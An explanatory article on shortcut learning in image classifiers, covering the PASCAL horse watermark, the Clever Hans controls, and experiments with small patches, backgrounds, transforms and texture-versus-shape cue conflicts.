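# Shortcut learning from low-level image cues and how to test for it with controlled comparisons

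## What is a shortcut, and which image cues count as low-level?

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model solves its task with a rule that its makers did not intend and that works only as long as the data keep some accidental regularity. In image recognition, the regularity is often something minor, such as a surface texture, a watermark in the corner or the noise of a particular camera. A model that relies on such a cue can match the benchmark score of a model that recognises the object, so researchers need experiments to find out which cue a model uses.

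An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "boat". Its developers collect labelled pictures and randomly split them into a larger training set and a smaller test set, which is held out of training. They adjust the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the training labels. The program's accuracy is the share of test pictures it labels correctly. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the chance accuracy, which is the score expected from guessing without looking at the picture. Chance accuracy is 50% with two equally common labels and 10% with ten. If 90% of the pictures have the same label, always giving that label scores 90%, so a classifier that scores 91% has learned very little.

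The held-out test guards against memorisation, since a program that only stored its training pictures would fail on new ones. It doesn't protect against shortcuts, because the split is random and any accidental pattern throughout the training pictures also runs through the test pictures. If two rules disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pictures from some source, their accuracies on that source can differ by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the true labels are. If they never disagree on that source, no number of test pictures from it will tell them apart.

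*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data (the independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d.", test) but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data (the out-of-distribution, or "o.o.d.", test). Only some of the rules that fit the training data pass the i.i.d. test, and fewer also pass the o.o.d. test. A shortcut fails the o.o.d. test because it relies on an incidental correlation that does not hold in the new data.

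Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to go by location. It did well on held-out pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Shape was the intended feature, meaning the property of the pictured thing that the designers wanted the model to use, but nothing in the training pictures marked it as the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging, so whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what someone wants the model to do.

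### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known real case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on it. One used Fisher vectors, an older design that pools statistics of small local patterns over the image and passes them to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. Both were scored by average precision, which reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every picture of the class above all the others. On sheep, the network scored 74.04% and the Fisher vector classifier 49.58%. On horses they were nearly level, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

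Bach and colleagues then computed heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards from the output score $f(x)$ and divides it among the pixels in shares $R_p$, so that $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. The network's relevance lay on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay almost entirely on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. The benchmark's photographs came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), watermarks were especially common in the horse pictures. Organisers and participants had overlooked the watermarks for years.

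About one fifth of the horse pictures have the tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) removed the tag from one of these pictures, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier classified it as a horse. Removing the tag from the horse picture left the network's output virtually unchanged. Each of these demonstrations used a single picture, although the Fisher vector classifier's average heatmap for the whole class is also concentrated at the bottom and in the bottom left corner.

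The tag cannot explain all of the classifier's horse detections, since four fifths of the horse pictures lack it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the heatmaps of the horse pictures, they found that the classifier used four strategies. It detected a horse with its rider, the hurdles and other equipment of a riding show, the tag in upright pictures, or the tag in wide ones. A model can evidently use both a shortcut and something closer to the intended rule for the same label.

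Other models have relied on similar marks. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a detector that had to pick out PASCAL horses as anomalies among ImageNet pictures. The detector's heatmaps highlighted the watermark, as well as bars and fences. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), CLIP, a model that learns by matching images with text, rated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a text logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn from images without text, relied on the truck.

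### Clever Hans

Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that performed in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for four years, and Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, spelled words and named musical notes. In September 1904 a commission that included a circus manager and the director of the zoo watched closely for signals, saw none and ruled out tricks. Because the commission did not know what a signal would look like, its failure to see one was only weak evidence that there was none.

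The psychologist Oskar Pfungst took over the experiments that autumn. He varied one condition at a time and kept the rest the same, and *Clever Hans* describes each test. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans had to tap the number on a card that either the questioner had seen or nobody present had. Hans got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner knew the number, and 8% of 49 when nobody did. For example, he tapped 14 when shown an 8 that von Osten could not see, but tapped 8 when von Osten knew the number.

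Hans therefore needed something from a person who knew the answer, and Pfungst next tested which sense was involved. He put large blinders on the horse and had the questioner stand either in view or out of view. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the failures. An earlier set of blinders had been too small. In 39 of 108 tests with them, it was unclear whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted the unclear cases as "not seen", which made it look as if the horse did not need his eyes. Removing only part of a cue from an image can cause the same error, because a model may use what remains and appear not to need the cue.

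Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. Questioners bent forward very slightly after asking a question and jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Finally, Pfungst produced the signal on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results.

Similar tests are used on image models. A suppression test weakens or removes one cue and measures the loss of accuracy, as the blinders did. A cue-conflict test uses images in which two cues point to different labels, to see which one the model follows. The sports car with the horse tag is an example, as, loosely, is the sum that came to 14. Such precautions are easy to forget, even in the field that invented them. Beran (2012) complained in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* that too many animal studies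 were still passing peer review without proper controls for cueing.

### Kinds of low-level cue

A low-level cue is a property of pixels or small regions that a program can read without recognising what the picture shows. The kinds overlap at the edges, but a rough sorting is useful:

- Texture is the fine, repeated pattern of a surface, such as the wool by which the Fisher vector classifier knew sheep while ignoring their exact shape.
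- Colour covers the hue and brightness of a picture or region, whatever the arrangement of things in it.
- Local patches are small pieces of the picture without the layout that joins them, and on some benchmarks even patches of blank background are enough to beat chance.
- Frequency content is the mix of rapid and gradual changes in brightness across the picture; some predictive high-frequency patterns are almost invisible to people.
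- Overlaid marks are tags, logos and the like, or their physical equivalents, such as the metal token that gave away the hospital to a classifier of chest X-rays.
- Processing traces are marks that compression, resizing, sharpening or the camera leaves in the pixels.

The deep network that did not rely on the horse tag had a different shortcut, which came from image preprocessing. The network accepts only square inputs, so its developers had padded the photographs to squares by repeating the border pixels. This gave most aeroplane pictures smooth blue margins, which the network used as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps by eye and found it only through the clustering.

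The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mostly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Bach and colleagues class the water as a contextual feature and the copyright tag as an artefactual one. The distinction seems right, because boats really do float, while the tag is linked to horses only through the habits of some Flickr users. People also recognise things faster in their usual surroundings, though removing those surroundings harms their performance less than it harms a network's. Whether reliance on water is a shortcut depends on where the model will be used, since it may work well enough in a harbour but fail in a boatyard.

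A low-level cue can be legitimate, since wool is a real property of sheep. A cue is low-level if a program can read it without recognising much in the image, whereas a rule that uses the cue is a shortcut only if it fails when a correlation breaks. A grassy background can be both context and texture, which makes reliance on context easier to measure than reliance on texture. Bach and colleagues divided the average relevance of pixels outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. The ratio was high for boats, as expected, and low for sheep, because the wool lies inside the box.

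### Three claims about a cue

"The model uses the watermark" can stand for three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest claim is that the cue predicts the label in the data. It concerns only the dataset, and one can establish it by counting how often the tag occurs in each class, or by training a simple classifier on the cue alone and comparing its held-out accuracy with chance.

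A stronger claim is that the model encodes the cue, meaning that its internal activations carry information about the cue. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations without changing the model. They record the activations $h$ at some layer for a set of images, then fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b > 0$ when the cue is present. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, mainly for language models, and explains that simple probes are preferred because a flexible one may memorise the answers instead of extracting them from the activations. To check a result, researchers can train the same probe on randomised labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. They can also probe a randomised version of the model, because a probe can recover a good deal even from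 random features.

The most important claim about a shortcut is that the model's decisions depend on the cue. A probe cannot establish this, because it does not involve the model's output. Belinkov describes experiments in which a probe could detect a property that was useless for the model's task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that activations can contain leftover information that later computation never uses.

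Testing whether a model depends on a cue requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the cue, holds everything else fixed and observes the output. The researcher can also intervene inside the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property, such as part of speech, from a language model's activations and measured the effect on the model's main task. Removing properties that were easy to probe did not always hurt performance much. By contrast, Belinkov cites an earlier experiment in which adjusting the activations with the help of a probe improved a language model's handling of grammatical number. A successful probe is therefore a reason to run an intervention, and the result can vary from case to case.

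In the horse photographs, a tag predicted the label for both classifiers, but only the Fisher vector classifier's decisions depended on it. The network's output stayed steady, which leaves open whether it encoded the tag. Painting out a tag may also leave a smudge that the model reacts to. A control edit of the same size in another corner accounts for this, much as Pfungst controlled for the effect of the blinders themselves by leaving them on in both conditions.

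## How much can a model learn from a small patch or a blank background?

Researchers test whether small regions of a picture predict its label by training a classifier on a small piece cut from every picture, with the original labels, and checking whether it beats chance on held-out pieces. If it does, part of a classifier's score on full pictures could come from something other than recognising the object.

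In *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, Model and Shamir (2015) cut a square of 20×20 pixels from the centre of each picture in nine benchmarks, too small for a person to tell what the picture showed. Their classifier, Wndchrm, computes 2,885 numbers that describe a patch's textures, edges, shapes and brightness, and discards the 85% that separate the training classes worst. It then labels a test patch by the training patches most similar to it, without using a neural network. Model and Shamir ran each experiment 20 times, with a new random split into training and test pictures each time, and then repeated the experiments with patches from random positions.

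| Benchmark | Chance | Centre patch | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-100 | 1% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| COIL-20 | 5% | 81.1% | 75.6% |
| NEC Animals | 1.7% | 33.7% | 31.5% |
| Fifteen Scenes | 6.7% | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| MSRCORID | 5% | 21.6% | 21.3% |
| PASCAL | 5.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| SUN2012 | 2.6% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Caltech 101 | 1% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.15% | 0.69% | 0.69% |

Accuracy was above chance on every benchmark, though PASCAL's margin is small enough to need a significance test. The objects in the top three were photographed under controlled conditions, whereas web collections such as Caltech 101 and ImageNet draw on many sources. Model and Shamir suspect that the photographic sessions made the classes easier to tell apart. If a photographer takes all the pictures of one object before moving on to the next, each class gets its own lighting and camera temperature, which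 leave slight differences in the pixels that a program can measure even if nobody can see them.

The results on the two COIL sets have a simpler explanation. Their makers photographed each object from 72 angles on a turntable and removed the background, so a centre patch shows the object's surface, which is real information about the object. The random split also put 60 of the 72 views in the training set and 12 in the test set, so about 98% of test views had an immediate neighbour on the turntable among the training views. A near-copy of a training patch is easy to label, regardless of the session. The COIL-100 figure, the most striking in the table, is therefore weak evidence of an artefact.

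NEC Animals is better evidence, because its pictures still have their standardised background. Model and Shamir took new patches from the bottom right corner, where there was no animal, and accuracy was again 33.7%. It rose to 45.5% with corners of 200×200 pixels. Since these patches don't show the animal, something in the background must differ between classes. The difference could come from the photography session, which Model and Shamir did not vary, or from something else, such as automatic exposure, which would brighten the same background behind a dark animal. Model and Shamir recommend photographing the training and test pictures in separate sessions as a remedy. This would also help to distinguish the two explanations, because only an exposure cue would remain.

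Neural networks can also classify images from small, blank patches. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which a network trained on blank 20×20 corners of the Yale Faces B photographs identified the person 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% by chance. On corners of endoscopy images from the Kvasir dataset, accuracy was 30.75%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

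### Do the patches carry over to another dataset?

A patch from a web photograph can easily contain fur, paint or sky, so a score above chance does not by itself indicate an artefact. Model and Shamir therefore trained their classifier on patches from one benchmark and tested it on patches from another. Evidence about the object should carry over, since a patch of fur suggests an animal in any collection, but an artefact of acquisition might not, because the makers of the second benchmark had different cameras, sources and habits.

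Model and Shamir used two classes, cars and animals, which four of the benchmarks share. Within a single benchmark, accuracy ranged from 62.7% for PASCAL to 72.6% for Caltech 101. Across benchmarks, all twelve pairings scored between 48.4% and 52.1%, about what guessing would give. The pattern was the same for cars and people in Caltech 101 and PASCAL. Accuracy was about 71% within Caltech 101 and 64% within PASCAL, but 52.0% and 49.3% across the two. Model and Shamir conclude that the patches contain nothing the classifier could use to identify the object.

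The scores show that the learned rule worked on one source and failed on the next, as a shortcut would. The conclusion about what the patches contain is less certain. Real texture may also fail to carry over, since 20 pixels can span a whole headlight in a small picture but only a bit of paint in a large one. The classifier might also have given nearly every patch from the new benchmark the same label, perhaps because all of them were sharper than the training patches. With two equally common classes, that would score about 50%, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from having no information.

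The test was also small. With Caltech 101 as the test set, each of the 20 runs had four pictures per class, for 160 predictions in all. The standard error is therefore about 4 percentage points, which is too large to detect a slight carry-over. The test also did not include COIL or NEC Animals, where the patches had worked best.

Model and Shamir also argue that a program should not be able to label a patch that people cannot label. That rule would work poorly for medical images, where programs can find information that people miss.

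*Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?* (2019) describes networks limited to small regions of a brain scan, some of them 9 pixels across. The networks predicted sex with 80.9% to 84.0% accuracy and age with an average error of 3.86 to 5.53 years, and small regions worked about as well as large ones. Unless differences between scanners were correlated with age and sex, the texture of the tissue contains information about both.

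### Eight pixels of background

PlantVillage, a widely used collection of plant disease pictures, has 54,305 photographs in 38 classes, such as potato leaves with late blight. Each photograph shows a single picked leaf on a plain grey or black background. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) kept only eight pixels of each picture, four from the corners and four from the midpoints of the sides. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was trained on these pixels and reached 49.0% accuracy on held-out pictures, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. As a control, Noyan repeated the test with pixels from the same eight positions in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds, and accuracy was 11.7%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

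PlantVillage's classes differ in size, and always guessing the largest would score about 10%. The model given eight pixels still scored far higher, but this baseline matters for Noyan's second experiment, which reduced each picture to a single measure of its blur. Accuracy was 11.7% for whole pictures, 10.0% for the leaf alone and 10.8% for the background alone. Noyan concludes that cutting out the background does not remove the cue. That is plausible, since the light and the camera also affect the leaf, but the scores are at or barely above the baseline, and spots on a diseased leaf could themselves change its measured blur.

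The eight-pixel test shows that the background predicts the label, but not whether a network trained on full pictures depends on it. Noyan describes an earlier study in which a network scored 99% on PlantVillage and 31% on pictures from other online sources. In that study, removing the backgrounds lowered the score by less than one percentage point. A network can therefore classify the pictures without the background, though it may then use the same lighting cues in the leaf. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026) proposes evaluating models on original, leaf-only and background-only pictures. It claims to be the first to quantify background bias in this field, although Noyan's test is four years older.

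### Swapping the backgrounds

Backgrounds in ordinary photographs often contain useful context, such as water around a fish. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9 to measure how much models use this context. The dataset has nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 5,045 training and 450 test pictures each. They made three background-only versions. One has a black rectangle over the object, another fills the rectangle with tiles of the surrounding background, and the last blacks out the object along its outline. Networks trained on these versions scored around 40–50%, both on matching test pictures and on the originals, compared with 11% by chance.

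The tiled version gives away the least about the object, since the black outline still shows the object's shape and even a rectangle shows its size and proportions. Networks trained on ordinary pictures from the nine classes scored 41.5% to 45.7% on the tiled version, although they had never trained on background-only pictures. Networks trained on the full ImageNet scored only 11.9% to 20.7%, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference.

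To test whether backgrounds affect decisions when the object is visible, researchers cut objects out and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. One set used backgrounds from pictures of the same class, and another used backgrounds from pictures of a random class. Both sets have the same cutting and pasting marks, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class. A ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Accuracy fell 19.9 points between the originals and the random backgrounds, but only 6.0 of those points come from the change of class. Across all the networks tested, the gap between the same-class and random sets was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on only the nine classes used in the test.

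Patch experiments cannot provide this evidence that a model depends on the background. Training on objects with random backgrounds can reduce that dependence. A network trained this way scored 17.3 points higher on such pictures than one trained on the originals, and only about 15% on backgrounds alone. It was less accurate on the original pictures, where the background is informative.

### Adding up the evidence from small patches

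A single patch of an ImageNet picture is weak evidence of the picture's class, but a model can pool evidence from many patches. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets to test how well this works. They started with a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3×3 filters, which combine neighbouring positions, with 1×1 filters, which process each position separately. Each output of the last filtering layer then depends on a patch of only $q \times q$ pixels.

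For each patch $p_i$, a BagNet computes 2,048 features $\phi(p_i)$ and multiplies them by a set of weights $w_c$ for each class $c$. The score for the whole picture is the average over its $N$ patches:

$$\ell_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c \cdot \phi(p_i)$$

The model averages the evidence from all the patches, so it ignores where they are in the image. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

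Brendel and Bethge measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest scores. A BagNet using patches of 17×17 pixels, about 0.6% of the picture's area, reached 80.5%, level with AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in image recognition. With 33×33 patches it reached 87.6%. Older methods that pooled local features had reached up to 75%. The class scores of a version with 9×9 patches had a correlation of 0.70 with those of VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer network. The correlation rose to 0.79 with 17×17 patches and 0.88 with 33×33 patches.

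The most informative patches often showed real parts of the object, such as a flamingo's beak or typewriter keys. Others showed things that usually appear with the object. For the tench, a large fish, these were fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. High accuracy from small patches therefore shows that a model can do well on ImageNet without learning how the parts of an object fit together, but it does not prove that there is an artefact.

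In a BagNet, masking several well-separated patches at once changes the score by exactly the sum of the changes from masking each one alone. Brendel and Bethge tested how closely ordinary networks follow this rule. VGG-16 showed little interaction between image parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more, so they seem to use larger arrangements of parts as well.

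### Sufficient input subsets

The experiments so far fix the region in advance. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, instead searched each picture for a small set of pixels that is enough for a trained network to keep its answer. Let $f(x)$ be the network's confidence in its predicted class for picture $x$, and $\tau$ a threshold such as 0.99. A sufficient input subset $S$ is a minimal set of pixels for which $f(x_S) \geq \tau$, where $x_S$ is the picture with every other pixel masked. The search goes as follows:

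1. Start with the full picture. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, by replacing it with the average value over all pictures, and record the confidence.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least.
3. Repeat until no pixels remain, keeping a record of the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

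This would take about 4 billion runs of the network for one 299×299-pixel ImageNet picture, so Carter and colleagues used a faster version for ImageNet. It estimates the effect of masking each pixel from a single gradient calculation and removes 100 pixels at a time.

On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes, the subsets averaged less than 5% of the picture at a threshold of 0.99. When Carter and colleagues kept only the last 5% of pixels in the removal order, a ResNet18 network labelled 94.8% of the pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for full pictures. With a random 5% of pixels, it scored 10%, which is chance. Four people who tried to label the pictures from the selected pixels got 19.2% right.

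They then trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. These scored 95.0%, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels are genuine statistical patterns in the benchmark. However, they used the first network to select those pixels from the whole picture, so the selection itself can encode that network's answer. In their supplementary results, a smaller network, ResNet20, scored 92.5% on full pictures but 94.9% when trained and tested on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had selected. Deleting most of a picture should not raise accuracy unless the selection supplies part of the answer. A random selection cannot do this, so the score of about 51% for ResNet18 networks trained on a random 5% of pixels is a safer estimate of how much a model can learn from that share of a picture.

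A pixel subset is also specific to the network that produced it. A second ResNet18, trained on the same full pictures, correctly labelled just 25.8% of the first one's subsets. A subset can also be enough for the network to label a picture correctly without being what the network relies on when given the whole picture.

On ImageNet, at a threshold of 0.9, the subsets averaged 9% of the picture and clustered near its borders. They covered the edge of the plate and the table in a picture of a pizza, and the sky in a picture of a traffic light. These positions should be interpreted cautiously because they can depend on the search. On CIFAR-10, the pixels selected for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom edge until Carter and colleagues broke ties at random, which moved them towards the centre. New networks trained on the selected tenth of each ImageNet picture scored 71.4%, but those trained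 on a random tenth still scored 64.5%. A random tenth is about 8,900 pixels spread over the whole picture, which may well preserve an object's outline.

### When there is no blank background

Some pictures, such as close-up medical scans, have no region that is clearly irrelevant. Erukude and colleagues proposed transforming the whole picture instead, then training and testing a new VGG16 network on the transformed pictures. They tried three main transforms:

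- A Fourier transform describes the picture as a sum of waves, so neighbouring points in the result stand for similar frequencies instead of neighbouring places.
- A wavelet transform separates coarse from fine detail but keeps track of where the detail is.
- A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, here 5×5 pixels, which smooths out noise and preserves edges.

*Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2024), a thesis posted online in 2025, adds a scrambling test. It cuts each picture into square tiles of 1, 16 or 32 pixels a side and shuffles them. The table gives the accuracy that each of the two works reports on full pictures.

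| Dataset | Chance | Original | Fourier | Wavelet | Median | Shuffled, 1 px | Shuffled, 16 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10% | 59% | 38% | 50% | 55% | 10% | 28.4% |
| Natural Images | 14.3% | 85% | 76.8% | 72.8% | 81.6% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| CT scans | 25% | 70% | 54% | 69% | 69% | 38% | 44% |
| COIL-20 | 5% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 13% |
| Yale Faces | 6.7% | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 18.8% | 9% |
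| Caltech 20 | 5% | 36.6% | 30% | 35% | 39% | 11.6% | 14.1% |

The Fourier transform lowered accuracy on every dataset, so it did not distinguish between them. The wavelet transform and the median filter lowered accuracy on the two collections of natural photographs, Imagenette and Natural Images. Accuracy stayed roughly the same or rose on the CT scans, COIL-20 and Yale Faces, where earlier work had found acquisition artefacts. Erukude and colleagues therefore propose that an artefact may be driving the classification if accuracy stays the same or rises after the transform, but they add that a drop does not prove that a dataset is free of artefacts.

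A steady score also does not prove that the network relies on an artefact. A face is still recognisable after light smoothing, and COIL-20 is so easy that its score may stay at 100% whatever cues the network uses. The rule also comes from the same six datasets that illustrate it, and some of their test sets are small. Yale Faces has 90 test pictures, so the rise from 70% to 80% amounts to nine pictures. When Erukude applied a median filter and then a Fourier transform to Yale Faces, accuracy dropped to 6.6%, which is chance level and may mean that training failed.

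Results from scrambled images are similarly hard to interpret. Shuffling single pixels preserves only the overall mix of colours and brightness, but that mix can still help identify a class, since aeroplanes tend to appear with blue sky and flowers tend to have bright petals. A score of 40.5% on Natural Images is therefore unsurprising, although Erukude treats any accuracy above chance as a sign of bias. Shuffling larger tiles also preserves local texture, which the BagNets used effectively.

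The scrambling results are also odd because the score on COIL-20 fell as the tiles got larger, from 20% with single pixels to 13% with 16-pixel tiles and 10% with 32-pixel tiles. Larger tiles contain at least as much information, since they can be shuffled further into single pixels. With only 140 test pictures, some of the drop may be noise, but the rest suggests that the network failed to learn information that was there. A low score after scrambling is therefore poor evidence that a dataset has no usable low-level cues.

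## Do image models rely on texture more than shape?

A BagNet is limited by design to classifying pictures from small patches, but an ordinary network can use the whole picture, so it takes experiments to find out whether it relies on local detail. Researchers had commonly assumed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across a picture, combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this against the alternative that the networks rely mostly on texture.

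Geirhos and colleagues first tested images with the texture removed. People recognised black silhouettes and edge drawings of objects much better than the networks did. However, the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed simply because drawings look so different. The researchers therefore wanted more natural-looking images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another.

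### The cue-conflict experiment

The experiment went as follows:

1. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car, bottle and clock. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. An elephant texture was a patch of skin, and a bottle texture was a crowd of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study labelled correctly.
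2. They merged object pictures with texture pictures by style transfer. This method adjusts an image until a trained network's activations match those for the object picture, while the correlations among the activations match those for the texture picture. One result has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.
3. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these the two categories were the same, which left 1,200 with a real conflict.
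4. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The networks classified the same images, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes grouped into the 16 categories.

If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

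Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 that gave the shape label for 11.7% of the 1,200 images and the texture label for 48.4%. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. This score excludes the other images, about 40% of the total, which the model gave neither label.

In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 labelled the cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant.

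### Changing the training pictures

To test whether a CNN could learn to rely on shape, Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, local texture is a poor predictor of the label. They used different style-transfer methods for the training and test images, so that a network could not succeed just by learning one method's effects. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original images.

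Stylising removed most of the local evidence. A BagNet limited to 9×9-pixel patches had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% when trained and tested on ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. A full ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 79.0% on stylised pictures and, without further training, 82.6% on the originals. A ResNet-50 trained on the originals scored 16.4% on stylised pictures.

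The evidence for the claim in the paper's subtitle, that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, is more mixed. In one set of tests, the network trained only on stylised pictures performed better than the ordinary network on most distortions, such as noise and low contrast, but not on blur. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, its error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was also much lower, at 60.2% against 76.1%. Training on both kinds of picture reduced the error score to 69.3, and further training on the ordinary pictures raised accuracy to 76.7%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more varied training pictures, regardless of their effect on shape bias.

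Hermann and colleagues tested whether less artificial changes could explain the texture bias. They first trained networks to classify conflict images by either shape or texture. The cleanest version used large letters built from small copies of another letter, so both tasks were solvable and the cues differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so the design of a CNN does not prevent it from learning shape.

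Hermann and colleagues then tested data augmentation, which randomly alters training pictures to add variety. The standard method cuts a random piece from each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. The piece often loses the object's outline but keeps its texture. When they used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

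Distorting the colours or adding blur or noise also raised shape bias, and the effects added up. Combining all three with larger crops, more frequent augmentation and longer training raised shape bias to 62.2%, at an accuracy of 71.1%. Shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of the total, so the network had become better at using shape on these images. Changes of architecture and training objective had smaller effects. Hermann and colleagues also found that they could extract shape information from the networks' later layers that the networks often did not use in their classifications.

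### Objections to the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it cannot show how well a model uses either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a model that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a model that gets 80% and 20% right. The problem also arises with real models. When Kim and colleagues stored trained ResNets at lower and lower numerical precision, the networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures fell but their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. On a new set of images, the networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture, so a rising shape bias may mean only that a model is losing sensitivity to texture faster than to shape.

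The list of permitted answers also affects how strongly CNNs appear to favor texture over shape. Kim and colleagues found that, when all labels counted, the top answer from ImageNet-trained CNNs matched the shape for an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture for 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages imply a shape bias of roughly 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list.

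A fair comparison also needs shape and texture to be equally recognisable. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the cue-conflict images and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture. People may therefore have chosen the shape partly because they could not tell what the texture was.

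*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) suggests that networks chose texture because style transfer spreads it over the background as well as the object. A network that adds up local evidence therefore gets much more of it for the texture's category. A 2018 control experiment supports this explanation. Geirhos and colleagues filled object silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. Burgert and colleagues also object that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. That would inflate the human score without explaining why networks chose texture.

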